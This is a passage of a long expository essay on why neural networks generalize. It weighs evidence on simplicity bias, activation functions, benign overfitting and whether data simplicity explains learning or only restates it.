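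| 0.8 | 43% | 720,000 to 1 in favour | 23 to 1 against |
| 0.5 | 29% | 3,500 to 1 against | 115 million to 1 against |

The learner in the last row gives a 20-bit rule about 33,000 times the weight of a 50-bit rule, but it almost never learns the 20-bit rule when that rule is true. The strongly biased network's prior was close to the one in the first row, with roughly equal total weight at every level of complexity.

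The critics' point about small sets applies to this calculation too, since a rule's length matters only because the weights depend on it.

Mingard and colleagues checked that complex rules were the problem by discarding every learned rule above a complexity limit, this time with 100 training examples. A learner with no other bias did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the true rule, and its error rose steadily as they raised the limit. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because it almost never learned complex rules. In 10,000 runs it found no rule with a complexity score above about 70, while the weakly biased network found none below that.

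They also tried ordinary images, with 1,000 training examples from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error again rose as they weakened the bias with larger weights or more layers. They then kept the same networks and randomized 25 or 50 percent of the MNIST labels. The more labels they randomized, the smaller the strongly biased network's advantage became.

The researchers couldn't make the simplicity bias much stronger than it normally is, so their experiments show the harm from too little bias but not from too much. They expect that too much would make complex rules hard to learn.

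### Simple rules that a network learns badly

The appendix to the 2023 version of the study reports experiments on the 32 strings of five binary digits, with the network trained on the answers for 16 of them. Under one true rule, the answer is the fourth digit, so the answers repeat 0011 when the strings are listed in counting order. Under another, the answer is 1 when the last two digits are equal and 0 otherwise, so the answers repeat 1001.

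Both rules take only a few words to state, and both lists of answers compress well. The strongly biased network learned the first rule easily but generalized much less well on the second, which none of 100 million random networks had produced. The network did worse than guessing on the parity rule, which depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd.

So a rule can be simple by the study's own measure and still match the network poorly. Such cases are rare, and more data can overcome the problem. With seven digits and 100 training examples, the network learned both difficult rules well. But these rare cases nearly hold simplicity fixed while the match varies, and test error was higher when the match was worse.

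A defender of the simplicity explanation could say that Lempel-Ziv compression is a crude measure and that "the last two digits are equal" is a complicated rule for this kind of network. This is plausible, since changing either digit alone changes the answer. But the defender would then need a way to measure that complexity without looking at which rules the network tends to compute.

### Where the bias comes from

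In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the bias by comparing untrained networks with different components. They gave each network random weights, computed its output on a regular grid of points, and measured how complex the resulting pattern was. They used three kinds of measure: how rapidly the pattern oscillated, what degree of polynomial it took to describe it, and how well it compressed. The measures largely agreed.

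The activation function mattered most. Many modern networks use the *ReLU*, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple patterns, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. The size of the weights makes little difference because doubling a ReLU's input only doubles its output. Networks that used tanh, sine waves or bell curves instead computed much more complex patterns as they got deeper or their weights got larger.

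Two other common components also lowered complexity: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range. Operations that multiply internal signals together raised it. The number of units per layer made no difference, so these results don't answer Wilson's question about why larger networks appear to be more strongly biased toward compressible solutions.

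Teney and colleagues also used sine waves to build a network with no bias toward any frequency. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. The usual training method worked on this network, but they found the network "practically useless" because it had no bias toward any level of complexity.

These results are evidence that some neural networks have no simplicity bias, and that the bias doesn't come only from training. It also depends on the network's components, which people chose largely because they worked well on the problems they cared about. The bias may therefore match common data partly because researchers discarded designs whose biases didn't match.

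### Designing a bias for each dataset

If the activation function sets the bias, a different one might suit some data better. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by having a program design an activation function for each dataset. Each function consisted of about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. The program trained a small network with the current shape, measured the loss on held-out examples, adjusted the points to reduce that loss, and began again with new random weights. The researchers then fixed the activation function and used it to train new networks in the ordinary way.

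In image classification, the new activation functions were hardly better than the ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at something very similar to the GELU, a widely used smooth version of the ReLU. When it started from a flat line, it found a wave-like shape that worked about as well. On these tasks, then, the usual simplicity bias is close to the best that the method could find.

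The same images gave a different result when only the form of the answer changed. Instead of choosing one of ten categories, the network had to output a single number that stood for the category, which Teney and colleagues then rounded to the nearest valid one. For CIFAR-10, the numbering is arbitrary, so neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated things. The networks in this table have four hidden layers, and guessing would be right 10 percent of the time:

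| Images | ReLU | Activation designed for the same images | Activation designed for Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 76.7% | 79.7% | 64.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 16.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% |

The activation function designed for clothing helped on CIFAR-10 but made the digit network 12 points worse. A bias can therefore help on one problem and hurt on another even when both involve classifying small images.

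To measure complexity, they followed a network's output along the straight path between two training examples, subtracted a straight line, and added up the remaining rises and falls. In the number-prediction tasks, more complex networks were more accurate, but there was no such relation for ordinary classification. On the house numbers, networks with different activation functions differed in accuracy even when they were equally complex, so the match between bias and data depends partly on something other than complexity.

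### Tables and clock arithmetic

Neural networks have long performed poorly on tabular data, where decision trees often do better. A small change in one column, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the right answer abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label. On 16 real datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than trees, and networks with specially designed activation functions closed the gap. The best version applied a separate activation function to each column before the rest of the network combined the columns. It sometimes beat the trees and, like them, produced sharp boundaries at particular values of a column.

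On some tabular datasets, simple functions did best and the ReLU worked well, while on others accuracy peaked at a much higher complexity. Murphy had found a similar pattern with decision trees.

The largest differences were on 22 small algorithmic tasks, including clock arithmetic. On a 27-hour clock, for example, 20 + 10 = 3. The network was trained on 80 percent of all possible sums and tested on the rest. A single activation function designed for all 22 tasks averaged 61.5 percent accuracy, compared with 19.9 percent for the ReLU. Activation functions each designed for a single task averaged 54.0 percent across all 22.

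For clock addition, the program produced activation functions shaped like sine waves, which repeat as the answers do. Teney and colleagues describe this as overcoming the simplicity bias, because the answers go up and down repeatedly. But clock addition is simple in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, since a one-line program can compute it. The ReLU network failed on this simple rule, and the new activation function helped by making the rule easy for the network to express. The experiment is evidence that a preference for smooth functions does not suit every task, but it leaves open whether a preference for short programs would have done well.

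### Simple features that mislead

A bias toward simple rules can also reduce accuracy when two features of the training data both predict the label. Teney and colleagues made collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, so its accuracy fell to chance when they made the digit uninformative in the test images.

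When trained on the same data, the network used the photographs more if its activation function was designed for them, and the digits more if it was designed for the digits. The effect was only partial, because after enough training the networks came to rely mainly on the simpler feature anyway. Designing the activation functions also required validation images in which only one of the two features was informative, so someone had to know beforehand which feature the network should use.

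Marty and colleagues explain such choices with the two-part descriptions introduced earlier. The number of bits for the rule is fixed, while the number for the labels grows with the dataset. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and is right for 80 percent of the labels, and a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and is right for 95 percent. With suitable probabilities, a label costs about 0.72 bits under the colour rule and 0.29 under the shape rule. The general formula for the number of examples at which the longer rule becomes worthwhile is

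extra bits to describe the rule / bits saved per label

The colour rule and the shape rule give equally long total descriptions at 1,900/0.436, or about 4,400 examples. With fewer examples, the colour rule gives the shorter one. A third rule that takes 20,000 bits and is right for 99 percent of the labels would give a shorter total description than the shape rule above about 88,000 examples.

To test this account, they made a version of MNIST in which a network has to tell whether a digit is smaller or larger than 5. The digit's shape is the reliable clue. Its colour is also correlated with the right answer, but the correlation depends on which of several sources the image came from. A small watermark at the edge of each image helps identify the source, but using it requires memorizing many arbitrary patterns.

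As the training set grew, the networks changed the features they relied on as the shortest total description predicts. More data can stop a network from relying on colour, because the shape rule then saves more bits in describing the data than it adds. Still more data can lead the network to memorize watermarks, which stop helping when images come from a new source. The network relies on shape at dataset sizes between these two.

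The colour rule and the watermark rule both predict new examples from the same mixture of sources reasonably well. They fail when the mixture changes, so these experiments don't refute the Occam thesis, which concerns new examples from the process that produced the training data. The experiments still matter in practice because people often use a model on data that differs from its training data.

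*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have resisted many earlier attempts. It proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts in a dataset. If the small network easily solves a problem known to be hard, the data probably contain a misleading clue. This preference against simplicity also depends on knowledge of the problem.

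### A theorem about harmless interpolation

Belkin's version of the razor picks the hypothesis with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data perfectly. Sometimes this works even when the labels are noisy, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) proves that it can't work on every problem, because success on some problems rules out success on others.

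Suppose that inputs of a certain kind have the label 0 with probability 0.7 and the label 10 with probability 0.3. The best prediction is the average, 3, if the penalty for an error is the squared distance from the label, but 0 if the penalty is the plain distance. A predictor that fits every training label exactly has zero training penalty in both cases, and for the linear predictors that Shamir studies, standard training leads to the same smallest-norm solution under either penalty. That solution's predictions on new inputs can't be close to both 3 and 0, so if fitting the training labels exactly is harmless under one penalty, it must be harmful under the other.

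Even the squared penalty can make predictions worse. Shamir considers data with a few informative inputs and a very large number of others, which let the predictor fit the noise in the labels. In the limit, the smallest-norm solution fits the informative inputs as if each example were weighted by 1/s², where s is the length of the vector of that example's other inputs. These weights make no difference in the limit if the true relation is a straight line plus noise, but if it is curved, they generally lead to a different line from the one that predicts best.

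Imprecision matters less in classification, because a prediction only has to fall on the right side of a boundary. If a linear rule would separate the two categories perfectly without noise, for almost any distribution of the informative inputs, some amount of label noise is harmless.

These theorems apply to linear predictors with a growing number of inputs, not to deep networks. In that setting, they support Wolpert's point about alignment without averaging over all possible rules, because the preference for a small norm stays the same and its success depends on the problem.

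### Whether the bias or the training made the difference

Changing a network's weights or activation function can also change how easily it trains, so a network might do worse because training failed rather than because its bias did not match the data.

Mingard and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation for their results. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly, and the priors came from networks that had never been trained. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best rules at that level would fit the training data. This predicted fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' rules would be, for both strong and weak bias. They got similar results from an extremely wide network in which they trained only the last layer.

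The problem is more serious for the specially designed activation functions. In one check on Fashion-MNIST, networks with a single hidden layer were trained to predict category numbers. The ReLU network reached 53.1 percent, and the usual method raised this to 57.2. An activation function designed only to fit the *training* data better reached 56.7, so most of the gain may have come from a better fit rather than from choosing better among rules that fit equally well. Luck in the search explains little of the gain, since repeated searches averaged 56.6 percent.

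The new activation functions made learning clock addition about ten times as fast. ReLU networks sometimes fit the training sums early but learn to predict the held-out sums only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. Training stopped after at most 60,000 steps, so the ReLU's 19.9 percent average on the algorithmic tasks may partly reflect slow learning.

Another confound in all these studies is that networks that compute simple rules also tend to be insensitive to small changes in their inputs. Larger weights in a tanh network change both properties together. Lower sensitivity could be what helps networks generalize, with short descriptions as a by-product. This is a serious possibility because the networks have trouble with short rules whose answers often change when the input changes slightly, such as parity.

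None of the experiments changed simplicity while keeping the match between bias and data fixed. The coin-toss scrambling described earlier would do this for the 128 strings without changing the test error. A network can therefore predict well without simplicity if its bias matches the data in some other way. In the networks people use, much of the match comes from a preference for simple rules. When Mingard and colleagues weakened that preference, the networks became much worse at learning simple rules.

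## Whether the simplicity of data explains the success of learning or restates it

Even if Goldblum and colleagues are right that neural networks prefer simple rules and that real data mostly follow simple rules, someone could object that this explains very little, because saying that the data suit the learner is close to saying that the learner works. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a version of this objection in their 2026 paper on networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.

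### From classes of hypotheses to single functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same pattern of explanation in work by Belkin, Wilson, Mingard and others. Many hypotheses fit the training data perfectly, so training must favour some of them. The favoured ones are smooth, or have a low norm or a short description, and researchers call this simplicity. Simple hypotheses are then supposed to predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training favours some hypotheses and, for the sake of argument, call those simple. But they see no reason to think that hypotheses that are simple in this sense predict well.

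The older theory does give a reason why whole classes of hypotheses generalize, because low capacity guarantees a small gap between training error and test error. Calling low capacity "simplicity" therefore names something that a theorem already connects to generalization. Single functions, however, are called simple before any such connection has been established. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that Occam's razor sounds so familiar that it makes a substantive assumption about the data look like ordinary good method. They add that almost any bias could pass for a preference for simplicity, since almost all of them restrict the possibilities somehow.

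Critics distinguish this complaint from the familiar point that every learner needs a bias that suits its problem. They argue that the older guarantee about the gap between training and test error holds whether or not the bias suits the problem, while the newer explanation depends entirely on the favoured hypotheses being good ones.

The experiment with random labels counts against one possible defense of the older theory, that training reaches only a small part of what a network can represent. If the set of reachable hypotheses were small, the networks would have made many training errors on random labels, but they made almost none.

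If labels are noisy, no guarantee that the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks to zero can apply to a network that fits every training label. When 10 percent of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, even the best possible hypothesis disagrees with 10 percent of new labels. The network's training error is zero, so its gap is at least 10 points, however many examples it has seen.

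Such a network can't have a very short description either. Stating which of the 50,000 labels are wrong takes about 23,000 bits, and a hypothesis that reproduces all the labels has to contain that information, however simple the rule behind the correct ones. Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin, whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, show how fitting wrong labels can be harmless in some linear models. On noisy data, only part of what the learner finds is simple. The learned function is the sum of a simple part, which does the predicting, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise and hardly affects predictions on new inputs.

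### Whether compression bounds are a counterexample

The Occam bound seems to be the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing, since it limits the test error of a single hypothesis using its training error and its length. They discuss it in a footnote, along with bounds based on the norm of a trained network. They reply that the norm bounds use the norm to pick out a class of networks and then apply the theory of classes, and that the results are usually vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly. Compression bounds give useful numbers, but only if the hypotheses that fit the data are also short in a code fixed beforehand. Lotfi and colleagues justify this condition by appealing to the structure in real datasets, which is an assumption about the data.

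This is a fair account of what a low test error requires, but the older theory has the same limitation, since low capacity doesn't ensure that a class contains a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves wonder whether Wilson's use of the Occam bound amounts to the older theory.

So for description length, the contrast between classes and single functions is less sharp than they suggest. It holds up better for smoothness and low norm, which don't by themselves give a function a short description. In both cases, we still need to explain why short or smooth rules fit real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers and endorse none.

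### A simple world

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) gives one answer from physics. A greyscale picture with a million pixels and 256 possible shades per pixel can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for the probability that a picture shows a cat would need a separate number for each form. Yet networks with a few million parameters do the job well, so the rules people care about must be a tiny and unusual minority of all possible rules.

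They argue that the laws of physics favour a similar minority. The formulas that give the energy of a physical system are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4. Things directly affect only their neighbours, and the same law applies everywhere. For example, a general formula of degree 2 for the probability of a recording of 1,000 successive air pressure readings from a microphone has about 500,000 adjustable numbers. That falls to a few thousand if each reading interacts only with the ones next to it, and to three if the relation is also the same at every moment. Networks can compute such formulas with few units, since four are enough to multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

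Complicated data can also come from a series of simple steps. The standard model of particle physics has 32 parameters, and according to Lin and colleagues these determine the probability of every possible megapixel image of a galaxy.

Lin and colleagues' argument is about which functions a network of reasonable size can represent, and they set aside how the network learns them. A network that can represent the right rule can usually also represent many wrong ones that fit the same examples. Lin and colleagues also concede that simple laws can produce messy data if some variables aren't recorded, or if the instruments record an arbitrary function of them.

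In the extreme case of encryption, a short program with a short key can turn a collection of photographs into what looks like noise. The encrypted files have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity as the originals, but a network trained on them would probably do no better than guessing. The physical account therefore predicts that networks will succeed where the recorded variables still interact locally and in the same way throughout, and fail as the recording scrambles them. Networks that did equally well on scrambled data would count against this account.

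The philosopher Chen (2022) proposes more generally, in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, other things being equal. He writes "laws" instead of "true" because of cases like a rival to Einstein's equation for gravity that permits everything the equation permits, plus a few arbitrary extra universes. The rival is more complex and can be less likely to be a law, but it can't be less likely to be true, because it is true whenever Einstein's equation is.

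Simple rules can produce complex results, and Chen doesn't infer that the world looks simple. Repeatedly squaring a number and adding a constant, for example, is enough to generate the Mandelbrot set, a pattern with new detail at every magnification. Even if the laws of physics are simple, the labels in a hospital database can depend on the habits of the people who filled in the forms. Chen considers simplicity vague, with several aspects, and doesn't offer a single measure of it.

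He treats the principle as something to accept before any investigation, partly because he thinks induction needs it. Evidence can overturn a particular simple law, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against the principle itself. This may be acceptable in a rule of reasoning, but it makes the principle a poor explanation of why a network can recognize dogs.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that people who call the world simple may be reasoning in the wrong direction. The success of machine learning could be evidence that the world is simple, but the question was why machine learning succeeds. This objection alone doesn't defeat the explanation, because a fact can be evidence for the thing that explains it, as a footprint is evidence that somebody walked past. But if the success of learning is the only evidence for a simple world, the explanation adds no fact that anyone could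 check separately.

### Tasks that people choose and build

Webb suggested in 1996 that real learning tasks are unusual because people design them. They look for attributes that relate to the answer in ways their programs can capture. He gave the example of a task whose labels come from a random number generator, which researchers would avoid and wouldn't mind failing to learn.

In the other example, the label is the number of missing entries in a record. This rule is very simple, but a program like C4.5 can't learn it if its trees can't test whether an entry is missing. Webb thought that most researchers wouldn't mind this failure either. If he was right, people choose tasks because they match their learners, not because the rules are simple, and a simple rule doesn't guarantee a match.

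Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a broader version of this view, in which people make data learnable by deciding what to measure, how to classify it and what to include in a dataset. They don't mean that anyone puts the patterns in by hand. An image network gets only colour values on a grid and has to find the patterns itself, but standard measurements and tidy categories may make the patterns easier to find.

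The way instruments record data can matter too. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose an instrument writes 0 for green and 1 for blue, so a light that stays green produces a string of zeros. A second instrument uses the same code until midnight and then reverses it, so the same light produces zeros followed by ones, and a constant string would mean that the light had changed colour. A learner that favours constant strings therefore predicts a steady colour with the first instrument and a change at midnight with the second. Kelly concludes that a bias that depends on such conventions can't by itself indicate anything about the world behind the data. On the data-construction view, however, the conventions are part of the explanation, because people build instruments whose output suits their methods.

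This view predicts that learners do better on carefully prepared data and on tasks that people designed with a learner in mind. Internet text is an awkward case for this view. As Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge, language models learn a great deal from it even though people did little to construct it as data beyond identifying it as language. But people did write it for other people to understand, so it is hardly unprocessed natural data either.

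Researchers' selection of learnable tasks can't be the whole explanation. If they generated large sets of labels by tossing coins and published only those that a short rule could fit, they would almost never have anything to publish. People can find learnable tasks because many exist in the world, or because they already know enough about a subject to build one.

### The statistics of photographs

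A more modest approach is to look for the structure in one kind of data at a time. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward do this for images in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), and some of their best evidence is older than modern deep learning.

In work published in 1994, Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey state park. They measured how strongly brightness varied at each level of detail, from broad patches of light and shade to fine texture. If k is the fineness of the detail, the strength of the variation was

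S(k) = A / k^(2 − η)

where A is a constant and η was 0.19. Each doubling of k therefore divides the strength by about 3.5, whether the detail is coarse or fine. A relation like this is called a *power law*, and it means that the statistics look much the same after zooming in or out. They are also surprisingly hard to destroy. When Ruderman turned every pixel either black or white, η changed only from 0.19 to 0.20.

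Ruderman later explained the pattern with an imaginary world of cardboard shapes. Each shape is a single shade of grey and lies at a random place, where it may cover parts of others. Two points have the same brightness if they are on the same shape and unrelated brightnesses otherwise. If the shapes have a suitable range of apparent sizes, the image follows the power law. Real photographs also show objects at many distances that partly hide one another, so brightness changes slowly within an object and jumps at its edge. Batterman and Woodward suggest that networks do well on images because training favours functions that behave similarly.

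Noam Levi and Yaron Oz have since found power laws in standard image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the power law can't be what makes the images easy to classify, because Levi and Oz also generated random data that follows the same law and contains no objects to classify. Batterman and Woodward agree that relations between pairs of pixels aren't enough. In tests on handwritten digits, relations among three pixels distinguished numerals better than relations between two did. They also cite experiments by Maria Refinetti and colleagues in which networks seemed to learn averages and pairwise relations early in training and more complicated relations later.

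A more serious problem is that most of these facts are about the pictures, not the labels. The experiment with random labels used ordinary photographs, with all their usual statistics, and the networks learned nothing that helped on new ones. A full explanation also needs a fact about how the labels depend on the pixels. Batterman and Woodward mention one such fact, that few photographs are halfway between a cat and a dog, so most examples are far from the boundary the network has to find.

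They use the random labels to answer a different objection, that any helpful feature of the data is really a restriction on what the network can learn. The network and its inductive biases are the same with real labels as with random ones, so the difference in results must come from the data.

Their account predicts that standard networks do worse on data without these features, and they point to tabular data, where studies from around 2022 found that tree-based methods usually did better. The evidence since then is mixed. Teney and colleagues closed the gap on 16 datasets by changing the activation function, which fits the account well. But Goldblum and colleagues' image networks predicted well on tables with no spatial structure, which is harder to explain if success depends on the statistics of photographs. An ordinary image network that matched the best methods on most tables would be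 strong evidence against the account.

Batterman and Woodward don't regard any of this as a defence of Occam's razor. They call the notion of simplicity "by itself, not very illuminating" and deny that any one ranking of hypotheses suits every subject. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe such local explanations as something of a retreat, since accepting them means giving up hope of a general principle. But these explanations rest on measurements that could have come out differently.

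### The charge of circularity

Suppose someone says that a key opens a lock because it fits. If "fits" only means "opens the lock", this explains nothing. If "fits" means that the cuts in the key match the pins in the lock, a locksmith can check the claim before trying the key.

How much the simplicity of data explains depends on how simplicity is measured. Goldblum and colleagues showed that labels are compressible by training networks on them and then compressing the networks. If a dataset counts as simple because a network can compress its labels, saying that the network learned the labels because they were simple explains little. It does add something, since compressing old labels is different from predicting new ones, and the Occam bound connects the two. But it doesn't explain why the network could compress the labels in the first place.

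The best way to avoid circularity is to measure the data's simplicity without using the network whose success needs explaining. A general compression program shrank the Amazon reviews, Goldblum and colleagues measured the complexity of number sequences in a small arithmetic language, and Ruderman and Bialek took their photographs long before anyone trained a modern network on similar images. Researchers can separately test the other half of the claim, that networks favor simplicity, by looking for this bias in untrained networks. The claim can also fail for a given dataset, as it does when the labels are random.

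This answer works better for the inputs than for the labels. Compressing a file of photographs doesn't show whether a short rule can tell cats from dogs. Testing this requires compressing the labels using the photographs, preferably by a method very unlike a neural network.

Suppose a decision tree and the corrections to its predictions together take far fewer bits to encode than the labels do. The claim that a neural network will also do well on this dataset is then a real prediction, because trees and networks have different biases.

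Networks don't always learn short rules successfully, as the ReLU networks' trouble with clock addition showed. If a defender of the simplicity explanation calls clock addition complicated *for a ReLU network* only because the network failed to learn it, then calling a task simple again only restates that the network learned it.

A stronger test would be to fix one measure of simplicity in advance and see whether it predicts which datasets networks learn and how many examples they need. Mingard and colleagues came close to this with strings of zeros and ones, where the measure worked for most rules but failed for a few. Goldblum and colleagues used real data, but they mostly compared it with random data, which is a much easier test to pass.

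Kelly's objection to one Bayesian defence of the razor applies here too. Proponents of that defence give simple theories a high prior weight and then point out that these theories end up favoured. Kelly replies that this reasoning "could equally 'explain' any prior bias and, hence, explains none". Someone who gave the high weights to complicated theories could defend that choice with the same calculation. He also compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer, which gives no information about the temperature because its reading never changes.

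The same goes for explaining a learner's success by what the data are like. If a learner that favoured complicated rules had done well, someone could have credited complicated data, and in Murphy's experiments with decision trees this was sometimes the right explanation. Saying that the data are simple is therefore informative only if someone could have examined them and found that they weren't. People have examined the text of product reviews and the brightness of photographs in this way. Most measurements of the labels that networks learn to predict have so far used neural networks.
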